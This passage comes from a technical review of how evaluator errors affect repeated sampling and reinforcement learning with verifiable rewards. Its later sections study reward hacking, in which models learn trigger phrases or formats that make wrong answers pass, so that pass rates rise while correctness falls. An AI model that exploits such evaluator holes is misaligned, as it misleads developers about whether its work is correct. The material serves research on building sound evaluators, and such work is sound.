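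With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, making no attempt was best.

The best number is finite because tasks differ in difficulty. On a single task, another attempt is worthwhile if the odds that a pass is correct are higher than the penalty. Those odds do not change from one attempt to the next, so the developer should either continue indefinitely or never start. In a mixed set, the first attempts solve most of the easy tasks, and later ones mainly add wrong answers to hard tasks. For the mixed set in the earlier table, the best number of attempts per task would be:

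| Penalty for a wrong submission | STRICT | LENIENT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

The finding that fewer than ten attempts is often best does not hold for every model. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of passes that were false rose slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of attempts could be much higher, especially with a low penalty. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The result also depends on a penalty each user must choose, and on tests written by people for short exercises. The ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass, but the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest because these models and benchmarks are now old.

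### Choosing how strict to be

Later work by Iyengar gives developers a method for deciding how to spend a fixed budget when the evaluator makes mistakes. The developer first runs a pilot with several attempts at each of a small set of tasks whose correct answers are known. The developer uses the results to estimate how difficulty and error rates vary between tasks, then applies the success formula to predict which settings will work best.

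In one experiment, an LLM judge estimated the probability that each of a coding agent's patches for 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks was correct. With one attempt per task, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the tasks, while submitting only patches with a probability of at least 0.5 solved 25.1%. The filter rejected some correct patches, and there was no other patch to submit for those tasks. Iyengar's method used no filter with one attempt, a lenient cutoff with two, and a stricter cutoff with four or more. STRICT also overtakes LENIENT at four attempts in the first table.

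Averaged over different numbers of attempts, these choices came within 0.33 percentage points of the best settings in hindsight on tasks outside the pilot. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 fell short by 2.62 points, and using no filter fell short by 3.58. When the method assumed that the judge had the same error rates on every task, it fell short by 2.36 points.

Adding judges is another way to spend the budget, but it can fail to help. A majority vote raises the ceiling on a task only if it increases the pass rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random from a pool of eight:

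| | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the pass rate of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in the pass rate of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling, one verdict | 71.7% | 56.9% |
| Average ceiling, majority of nine | 71.8% | 63.8% |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges passed the same third of the wrong answers, so a vote among them mostly repeated their mistakes. On GPQA, the judges' false passes overlapped less, and voting raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

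### Dividing attempts between tasks

When a budget covers many tasks, the developer also has to decide how many attempts each task gets. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing computing effort between inputs and found at least 13 that give the hardest tasks the most attempts. This works well when the budget is large enough for the model to solve most tasks, but poorly when most tasks are too hard for the model.

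With a perfect evaluator, if each attempt at a task has probability r of succeeding (the task's base rate), an attempt after k earlier ones adds r(1 − r)^k to the expected number of solved tasks. After four attempts, a fifth attempt adds 0.082 on a task with a base rate of 20%, but only 0.041 at 5% and 0.001 at 80%. Tasks of medium difficulty benefit most, since easy ones are probably solved already and the hardest will probably fail again. Bae tested published rules that give harder tasks more attempts. On sets of tasks that models mostly failed, the best of these rules captured at most 13% of the possible gain over an equal split, even with the true base rates as input.

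When an evaluator can confirm success, the simplest policy is to attempt the unsolved tasks in turn. Bae compared this with a policy that favours tasks on which a related model had succeeded before. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, Pythia-1.4B, a very weak model, solved 27% of MATH problems under the second policy and 14% under the first.

Bae then added errors to the evaluator. In that set of simulations, the informed policy's advantage for Pythia-1.4B changed as follows:

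| Evaluator | Advantage over taking turns |
|---|---|
| No errors | 11.1 points |
| 20% false fails | 12.1 |
| 1% false passes | 10.1 |
| 2% false passes | 6.7 |
| 5% false passes | 0.6 |

When a correct answer fails by mistake, the task stays in the queue and a later attempt can still solve it, whereas a false pass removes the task for good. With a false-pass rate of 5%, a task that the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of getting a false pass within 16 attempts. Taking turns then also stops spending attempts on such tasks, but only because wrong answers to them have been accepted. Even STRICT's false-pass rate of 2% would remove about 40% of the advantage, although it looks negligible in an accuracy figure.

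### Evaluators that give a score

When a reward model or an LLM judge gives a score, the balance between false passes and false fails depends on the cutoff for a pass. The evaluator's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct work that passes against the share of wrong work that passes, with one point for each cutoff.

At a given base rate, the ceiling depends only on (1 − f)/p, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that work is correct. On the plot, that factor is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point. Someone who can make many attempts can use a very high cutoff, so the ceiling ultimately depends on the corner of the curve where hardly anything passes.

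In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when an imperfect verifier is used in repeated sampling, accuracy with unlimited attempts depends on the slope of the verifier's ROC curve near the origin. They also showed that results with many attempts generally cannot be predicted from results with few, and confirmed both conclusions in experiments with Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems.

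Two hypothetical evaluators show why small experiments miss the difference. At one cutoff, both match STRICT, passing 82% of correct work and 2% of wrong work. At a higher cutoff, both pass 41% of correct work, but the first passes 1% of wrong work and the second passes 0.1%. If 20% of attempts are correct, the higher cutoff leaves the first evaluator's ceiling at 91.1% and raises the second's to 99.0%.

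With four attempts, either evaluator gives a success rate of about 29% at the higher cutoff and 49.9% at the lower one. A developer would therefore choose the lower cutoff and see no difference between the evaluators. Labelled data may not reveal the difference either, because out of 200 wrong answers, the first evaluator would pass an average of two at the higher cutoff and the second would pass 0.2.

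Real reward models can be very weak in this corner. Bae took problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time and set cutoffs that passed about 1% or 5% of wrong answers:

| Reward model | Problems | Correct answers passed at 1% false passes | At 5% false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen process reward model | MATH-500 | 15% | 54% |
| InternLM2 | MATH-500 | 2% | 7% |
| ArmorRM | GPQA | 3% | 5% |
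| Qwen process reward model | GPQA | 2% | 3% |

A model that scored answers at random would pass 1% and 5% of the correct ones at the two cutoffs, so the GPQA scores contain almost no information here. On MATH-500, the Qwen model is useful, but a stricter cutoff loses many correct answers. With an average of two attempts per problem, the lower cutoff led to correct answers on 12.6% of problems and wrong ones on 7.2%. The higher cutoff led to correct answers on only 3.5% and wrong ones on 1.5%, so the share of submissions that were correct rose only from about 64% to 70%.

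A reward model's cutoff also needs resetting when the model that produces the answers changes (a fixed test suite has no cutoff to reset). At a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger share of the wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the smaller 8B version. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. The stronger model's answers had apparently earned higher scores overall, whether or not they were correct.

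Better evaluators can keep repeated sampling useful for longer. *FineVerify* (2026) breaks a research question into smaller questions and checks each candidate answer against evidence for each smaller question. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of search agents, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. Dorner and colleagues' argument implies that we cannot tell from these results where the gains will stop.

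### Submitting the highest score

Instead of setting a cutoff, a developer can submit the attempt with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. Something always gets submitted, so a low score for a correct attempt does harm only if a wrong attempt scores higher. The ceiling becomes the precision at the very top of the scores, which Iyengar notes can be higher or lower than the precision of all passing attempts.

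More attempts can therefore reduce accuracy even on a single task. Suppose that 20% of attempts are correct and an evaluator scores them above all the others except for 1% of attempts, which are wrong but get the highest scores. Best-of-N succeeds if there is at least one correct attempt and none of these top-scoring wrong ones, so its probability of success is 0.99^N − 0.79^N. This peaks at 83% with 14 attempts and falls to 37% with 100, because by then a top-scoring wrong answer has probably appeared and been selected. If the developer instead set a cutoff that passed all the correct attempts and only these wrong ones, and picked at random from those that passed, the success rate would level off at 95%.

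Iyengar's results differ between subjects in a similar way. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of evaluators was 86% to 93% accurate with 4 to 64 attempts, compared with about 81% for choosing by the LLM judges' pass-or-fail verdicts. On GPQA, choosing by the same scores was about 43% accurate, worse than choosing by a single judge's verdict (46% to 49%).

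Dorner and colleagues found that sampling until an attempt clears a cutoff beats best-of-N for the same amount of computing, although the two reach the same accuracy with unlimited attempts. Iyengar found that, on the SWE-bench patches, choosing the highest-scoring attempt beat every cutoff tested when there were two or more attempts. The results probably differ because Iyengar gave every task the same number of attempts and counted a task with no pass as a failure, whereas someone who samples until a pass can use the attempts saved on easy tasks to continue with hard ones.

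## Training on verdicts whose errors the model cannot exploit

A developer can also use verdicts to change the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts many problems, an automatic evaluator passes or fails each attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like those that passed more likely. Training then rewards wrong work after a false pass and discourages correct work after a false fail.

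Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of attempts, so training can work despite a surprising number of them. They are less dangerous than errors a model learns to trigger, which can become more common as training goes on.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into an update

A common method for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16.
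2. The evaluator gives each attempt a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each verdict.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's verdicts, a measure of their spread. This gives the attempt's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

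If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a rare pass has a large effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### What random errors do to the signal

J is the pass rate of correct work (1 − f) minus the pass rate of wrong work (p). Random errors therefore shrink the average gap between verdicts on correct and wrong work from 1 to J, which is 0.8 for both STRICT and LENIENT.

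The division in step 4 makes the two evaluators differ. In a large group, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of attempts that pass, so the average gap in advantage is

signal = J / √(s(1 − s)).

| Correct attempts | Perfect evaluator | STRICT | LENIENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.08 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.69 | 2.08 |

When the model gets a problem right in 20% of attempts, STRICT's signal is about 23% larger than LENIENT's. LENIENT passes 34% of the attempts and STRICT only 18%, so LENIENT's verdicts have a larger spread, and dividing by that spread leaves a smaller signal. At 80%, LENIENT's signal is larger, so STRICT suits problems the model usually gets wrong and LENIENT suits those it usually gets right.

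The difference is smaller in practice because real groups are small. With eight attempts per group and 20% of attempts correct, STRICT's signal is only about 11% larger than LENIENT's. STRICT gives all eight attempts the same verdict in one group in five, compared with about one in 28 for LENIENT, and the model learns nothing from these groups.

### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this signal does over a whole training run. They treat each problem as a competition between correct and wrong kinds of answer. In the simplest case, with one of each, the share of correct attempts r changes at a rate proportional to

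J / √(s(1 − s)) × r²(1 − r)².

Everything except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, correct answers become more common until they take over.
- If J is 0, the share of correct answers only drifts at random.
- If J is below 0, wrong answers take over.

The factor r²(1 − r)² is the same for every evaluator. It slows progress when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If the model never produces a correct answer, r stays at zero even with a perfect evaluator.

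Rad and colleagues summarise the case where J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends. As a rule of thumb, training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training without noise. However, many training programs also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, so training settles where the penalty balances the signal. A smaller J moves that balance closer to the start, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

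The prediction also applies to each task separately, and a positive average J can hide tasks where J is zero or negative. Suppose, as in the retry loop, that STRICT's false fails are concentrated on 18% of tasks, where it rejects every correct program. Only wrong programs can pass there, so J on those tasks is −0.02, and training slowly makes correct programs rarer. If LENIENT passed every program on 18% of tasks, J there would be 0. The model would learn nothing from those tasks, but the verdicts would not push it towards wrong answers.

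### Runs with artificial errors

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test results as correct and randomly reversed some of them, independently for each attempt. The model went through the problems twice, with attempts in groups of eight, and the researchers repeated each setting five times.

| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | New problems solved after training |
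|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The score rose when J was positive, fell when J was negative, and barely moved when J was 0. At J = −0.1, the score collapsed very fast for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the model's answers grew longer as it got worse. The training software fails any answer that exceeds the length limit, which would have added false fails and pushed J even lower.

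The two runs at J = 0.3 differ in the direction expected from the signal formula. Few of the model's attempts were correct at the start, so when the evaluator passed 70% of the wrong ones, false passes outnumbered correct passes. If every problem had a success rate of 12.8%, the signal in groups of eight would be about a quarter larger with the false fails than with the false passes.

Rad and colleagues give a different explanation, but their theory wrongly favours the run with false passes. It predicts that the remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if there are no false fails, but only as the inverse of training time if there are some. The theory also describes a model that is almost always right, not one that solves 16% of problems.

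These results support the claim that noisy verdicts slow learning more firmly than the claim that they leave the final outcome unchanged. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the scores were still rising, so nobody knows whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

### Errors that hit a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP exercises, and the reward was the share of tests its code passed. In the main experiment, each time an exercise came up, they decided afresh whether to reverse every test result for all 16 attempts in the group.

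Without noise, the average test score on 90 held-out exercises rose from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the clean run's. Noise at 20% may still be harmful, because the 95% interval for the difference at that rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The final score was 1.4 points below the clean run's at 25% and 2.0 points below at 30%. At 40%, the best score during training was 8.3 points below the clean run's best, and at 50% it was 30 points below.

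Reversing every verdict in a group is an unusually mild error. It multiplies every advantage in the group by −1, so reversing a share *e* of groups makes the average update 1 − 2*e* times the correct one, which still points the right way if *e* is below 1/2. Independent errors also change the order of attempts within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of attempts independently, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when they reversed 10% of groups. Only two runs used independent errors, but those errors are closer to the ones STRICT and LENIENT make.

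The current version of this study explains why its experiment cannot support preferring high-precision evaluators over high-recall ones, although other researchers have cited it as a reason to do so. To create unequal error rates, the team made two random draws for each group of attempts. One determined whether all passes became fails, and the other whether all fails became passes. The update was correct if neither change occurred and reversed if both did. If only one occurred, every attempt got the same verdict, so the model learned nothing from that group.

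With STRICT's error rates, the update would be correct 80.4% of the time, reversed 0.4% and empty 19.3%. LENIENT's rates give the same percentages, because swapping the two error rates only swaps the two random decisions. The experiment therefore could not have distinguished STRICT from LENIENT, however long it ran. In the two closest settings, with rates of 5% and 15%, the best scores were 0.900 for the stricter setting and 0.906 for the more lenient one. Each setting was run only once, so the difference is best treated as chance.

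### Why the reported losses differ

The next table expresses each result as a share of the improvement that training produced without noise.

| Study | Errors | J | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of whole groups reversed | 0.8 | almost all |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of attempts reversed independently | 0.8 | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of single test results reversed independently | 0.8 | 92% |
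| Rad and colleagues | 20% false passes, 10% false fails | 0.7 | 73% |
| Rad and colleagues | 70% false fails | 0.3 | 40% |
| Rad and colleagues | 70% false passes | 0.3 | 23% |

Training length probably explains much of the gap between the two teams' results. Rad and colleagues' model saw each problem twice. Plesner and colleagues' model saw each exercise about 33 times, with new random errors each time, and training continued until the scores had nearly levelled off. If noise mainly slows learning, scores at the end of a long run will show little of its effect.

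Part of the improvement in Plesner and colleagues' runs may also have had little to do with correctness. Responses without a properly marked block of code received a penalty that the artificial noise did not change, so the model could still learn to format its answers. Even with half of the groups reversed, where J is 0, the best score reached 0.599, well above the starting point.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a less reassuring result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, with verdict errors that depended on how an answer was written. The false-pass rate was 20% throughout. The false-fail rate was 5% for answers in a standard format and 45% for answers in riskier formats, such as decimals. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, so a correct answer was always more likely to pass than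 a wrong one.

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts improvement under these conditions, but the model's average score on six sets of problems fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%. A positive J therefore does not guarantee learning. The cause of the drop isn't clear. One possibility is that the same text always got the same mistaken verdict, so repetition could not average the mistake away.

The choice of model matters too. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained on incorrect rewards. Zhu and Kang replied in 2026 that noise does damage training. Most of the experiments here use small Qwen models, so other models may not tolerate the same share of errors.

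### False fails in real answer checkers

The errors of real evaluators are unintended and seldom random. For answer checkers, the main concern is false fails. TinyV, a small language model that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, re-examines answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Cai and colleagues report that over 38% of the rejected answers in one mathematics training set were correct.

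The 38% is a share of the rejected answers, not a false-fail rate. If the checker had passed half of the answers, with no false passes, the false-fail rate would be about 28%. Plesner and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues found training improved when they reduced these false fails.

But a second evaluator can also add false passes. Suppose another model re-examines the answers STRICT rejects, and accepts all the correct ones but also 15% of the wrong ones. Together, the two have no false fails and a false-pass rate of 16.7%, so J rises from 0.80 to 0.83. Yet when 20% of attempts are correct, the signal in a large group falls from 2.08 to 1.77, because most of the rejected answers were wrong and the second model accepts many of them.

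Something like this may have happened when Cai and colleagues used TinyV in training. They compared three sources of reward for four models and averaged the scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Checker, with TinyV reviewing its fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
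| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% |

Adding TinyV's reviews lowered the score for three of the four models. The checker alone produced better results than the LLM judge in every case, and Llama performed worse after training with the judge than before training. This agrees with the idea that false passes do more harm when most attempts are wrong, but the team did not measure the error rates of the three reward sources, so other differences between them could be responsible.

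### Training on tests with holes

For test suites, the main concern is wrong programs that pass. These errors are systematic, so repetition doesn't average them out. Rajan audited coding benchmarks, found many such errors, and called for an experiment to show how they affect training.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran that experiment on MBPP, whose original suites have about three tests per task. One group of models trained on the original tests, and the other trained on about 105 extra tests per task from MBPP+, without the originals. Everything else was the same, with five runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct per group, each trained for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its criteria before these runs, which prevented choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

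The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on 292 new tasks, the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points better. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had chosen as the largest acceptable loss.

This is good evidence that the holes did little damage in absolute terms. But training improved both groups by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on another set of exercises. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain, so the experiment can't rule out that the holes removed a substantial part of the benefit of training.

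The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the first model that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were truly wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others included correct programs that the extra tests rejected, programs that failed on invalid inputs, and programs that ran out of time. The models in the second group had therefore trained with false fails. For two other small models, 45.4% and 62.8% of such programs were truly wrong.

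### Why the holes did little damage

If a model were learning to use the holes, false passes would become more common during training, but they made up about 15% of the rewarded programs in both the first and last quarters of the run. Zhang also trained the other two models for 800 steps and found no increase in either, although the test on one could easily have missed a modest increase.

The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating one program that passed. A correct program and a false pass in the same group get the same reward, so the update does not favour the false pass over the correct program. The exception is a group in which every pass is false, which happened in 11.9% of the first model's groups with at least one pass.

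False passes were heavily concentrated in certain tasks, and a check that takes little compute could find these tasks before training. Zhang collected 16 attempts at each task from the untrained model and, among the attempts that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false passes, though some of those 18 needed repairs to the extra tests rather than the original ones.

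It is less certain whether models do worse on new tasks whose original tests have holes. On such tasks, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests than after training on the extra ones, while the second did 1.4 points better.

### Correcting the reward

When the error rates are known, a training program can correct each verdict. A good corrected reward should average 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work. The raw verdict averages 1 − f, or p + J, for correct work and p for wrong work. Subtracting p and dividing by J gives the right averages:

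corrected reward = (verdict − p) / J.

| Evaluator | Reward for a pass | Reward for a fail |
|---|---|---|
| STRICT | 1.225 | −0.025 |
| LENIENT | 1.025 | −0.225 |

With LENIENT, for example, wrong work passes 18% of the time and fails 82% of the time, so its average reward is 0.18 × 1.025 − 0.82 × 0.225 = 0. The same algebra gives the Rogan–Gladen correction for a reported score.

Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction and point out that ordinary GRPO cancels it. Step 3 subtracts the group's average, which removes p, and step 4 divides by the spread, which removes J, so the advantages are the same as with uncorrected verdicts.

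To avoid this, Cai and colleagues skip the division by the group's spread. They also replace the group's average with the average corrected reward of the other attempts. But p still cancels, because it appears equally in an attempt's reward and in the average that the program subtracts. What remains is

(verdict − average verdict of the other attempts) / J.

The correction therefore only changes the step size and the weighting of problems, because the program no longer divides by the spread. In the experiment with errors that depended on format, the correction raised the final score from 17.6% to 31.2%. Knowing the false-pass rate can't explain this large improvement. Plain training without the division by the spread might have done as well at a suitable step size.

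### Where the correction matters: computer-use agents

The correction has a real effect when attempts in the same group have different error rates. This can easily happen with computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Suppose such an agent can book a meeting through a website or a calendar program, and succeeds 20% of the time either way. An LLM judge looks at the final screen. It behaves like LENIENT for the website, where a confirmation page looks much the same whether or not the details are right, and like STRICT for the calendar program.

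With raw verdicts, 34% of the website attempts pass but only 18% of the calendar attempts do. GRPO would then teach the agent to prefer the website, although the website is no more reliable. If the program corrects each verdict using the error rates for the method used, both methods average 20% and GRPO no longer favors the website.

To estimate those rates, the developer would need a separate set of human-marked attempts for each method. The developer would also have to revise the correction as the agent changed, since the agent's new mistakes could be harder for the judge to detect. Cai and colleagues show more generally that correcting with a single average rate leaves some bias in the update if errors depend on the style of an answer.

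### Learning mainly from fails

The false-pass rate is often harder to estimate than the false-fail rate, f, so Cai and colleagues propose a second method, the forward correction, that needs only f. The program multiplies each update by f if the attempt passed and by −(1 − f) if it failed.

| Evaluator | Multiplier for a pass | Multiplier for a fail |
|---|---|---|
| STRICT | +0.18 | −0.82 |
| LENIENT | +0.02 | −0.98 |

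The two multipliers average zero for correct work and −J for wrong work. On average, the update therefore has no direct effect on correct answers but makes wrong ones less likely, which leaves more probability for the correct ones.

To estimate f during training, Cai and colleagues have TinyV review a random sample of the answers the checker rejected. Suppose STRICT judges 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are correct, and passes 180 and fails 820. If TinyV reviews a quarter of the fails and finds nine correct, the estimate is 36 false fails, and f is 36/(36 + 180), or 16.7%. The true rate is 18%. The estimate is slightly low because the method assumes that every pass was correct, but 16 of the 180 were false.

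In the experiments with real evaluators, this method produced the best average for all four models. In the order of the earlier table, the averages were 33.7%, 53.2%, 17.3% and 43.1%, compared with 31.6%, 50.8%, 15.9% and 41.1% for the rule-based checker alone. As with the backward correction, some of the benefit may come from dropping GRPO's usual scaling.

With LENIENT, the forward correction is almost the same as learning only from fails. This seems sensible because LENIENT's fails are far more trustworthy than its passes. If 1% of attempts at a hard problem are correct, only about 5% of the attempts LENIENT passes are correct. When one attempt in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, so the largest update in the group usually reinforces a wrong answer. Learning only from fails avoids this, and it can also use groups in which every attempt fails, which give GRPO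 no training signal.

False passes still do harm when the model learns only from fails. A wrong answer that passes avoids the penalty that other wrong answers get, so it becomes relatively more likely even if the program never rewards it. If a pass has multiplier *a* and a fail has multiplier *b*, the average gap between correct and wrong work is (*a* − *b*) × J, so learning only from passes, only from fails or from both pushes the model in the same direction on average.

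The two methods differ in how much their updates vary by chance. If attempts affect the model by similar amounts, this variation depends on the average squared multiplier. With LENIENT and 20% of attempts correct, the average squared multiplier is 0.66 for learning only from fails and 0.22 when the program subtracts the average verdict. At 80% correct, the figures are 0.18 and 0.15. Learning only from fails adds little noise on easy problems, where fails are rare. On hard problems it makes the updates much noisier, because the model has many ways to be wrong, and making one wrong answer less likely gives it little information about which answer is right.

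## Training on verdicts whose false passes the model can learn to trigger

A false pass is exploitable when it depends on something the model can learn to produce, such as a certain phrase or an unusually short answer. If a wrong answer passes because it contains a certain phrase, GRPO makes that phrase more likely, so more wrong answers pass, which reinforces the phrase further. The false-pass rate rises even though the evaluator stays the same, because the answers it judges have changed.

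A systematic false fail usually has the opposite effect. If an answer checker rejects "1/2" but accepts "0.5", a model that sometimes writes decimals earns rewards only for the decimals and gradually stops writing fractions. The false-fail rate falls even though the checker hasn't been repaired. Gupta and Joshi report a case like this, in which models learned to put their answers in the format that the Math-verify library accepts.

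### How a 2% false-pass rate can take over

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and all of STRICT's false passes come from one phrase. The phrase appears in 2% of wrong answers and in no correct ones, and it guarantees a pass. Correct answers still pass 82% of the time. In a simple model of training, each kind of answer becomes more common according to its pass rate:

share at time t ∝ starting share × e^(pass rate × t).

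The last column repeats the calculation for LENIENT, with the phrase in 18% of wrong answers and correct answers passing 98% of the time.

| Training time (arbitrary units) | STRICT: answers that pass | STRICT: false-pass rate | STRICT: correct answers | LENIENT: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 81% | 75% | 79% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | almost 100% | 67% | 53% |
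| 20 | 95% | almost 100% | 25% | 48% |
| 30 | 99% | almost 100% | 5% | 43% |

With STRICT, correct answers and answers with the phrase both replace ordinary wrong answers at first, so the model improves. Answers with the phrase then replace the correct answers too, because they pass every time. The pass rate rises throughout, so someone who watched only the pass rate would think the run was succeeding.

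LENIENT starts with nine times as many false passes as STRICT but does less damage in the long run. It rarely fails correct answers, so the phrase has only a small advantage over them. If STRICT had no false fails, the phrase would have no advantage, and the share of correct answers would level off at about 93%. False fails therefore increase a trick's advantage over correct answers. With real models, training also favors a trick because the same phrase works on every problem, while each problem needs a different correct answer.

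### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies exploitable errors under controlled conditions, using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the team could add any error to the evaluator and still know which answers were correct. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each problem.

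The added errors included random ones and several systematic ones. Some evaluators passed any answer that contained a certain word, or any answer within a set margin of the right number. Others failed correct answers that used a common marker for displayed formulas, or correct answers that lacked it. The table shows what share of answers to 500 new problems were correct after training.

| Error added to the evaluator | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
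|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, 50% false passes | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, 50% false fails | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
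| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three types. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends near the score it would have reached with a perfect evaluator. In a plateau, it stops improving too early. In a collapse, it gets worse. Random errors and systematic false fails caused delays, while the exploitable false passes caused plateaus or collapses.

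The plateaus represent less improvement than they seem to. The untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of the problems when the team made its word choices less random, so a score of 64.3% after training with the "Certainly" error is only a modest gain.

The pattern held in three repetitions with different random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run on a 32-billion-parameter model. All of these runs used the same kind of arithmetic problem. Because the researchers chose the errors, the experiment shows what exploitable errors can do but not how common they are.

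Rad and colleagues' rule that learning depends on the sign of J assumes constant error rates, so it does not predict these outcomes. With the 10% margin, the false-pass rate was close to 100% by about step 50, so J fell to about zero. Almost every attempt in a group then got the same verdict, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

Real answer checkers also have such margins. One that Xin tested allows a margin of one part in 10,000. When Egashira and colleagues trained a Qwen model that already followed instructions, even that margin caused a plateau, and all the larger margins they tried caused a collapse.

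### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Both words guaranteed a pass, but they had different effects on the rest of the answer. With "Certainly", the model started with the word and then usually solved the problem properly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. It had no way to run the program, so the final number was almost always wrong.

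Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They calculate each answer's advantage as in GRPO but with correct verdicts, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger.

For example, if two of four attempts are correct, those two have a true advantage of +1 and the other two have −1. A word that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. A word that appears only in one wrong attempt has a conditional advantage of −1.

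To test whether this number predicts the outcome, the team trained about 60 copies of OLMo3-7B, each with a different three-word trigger. All the triggers appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
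| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

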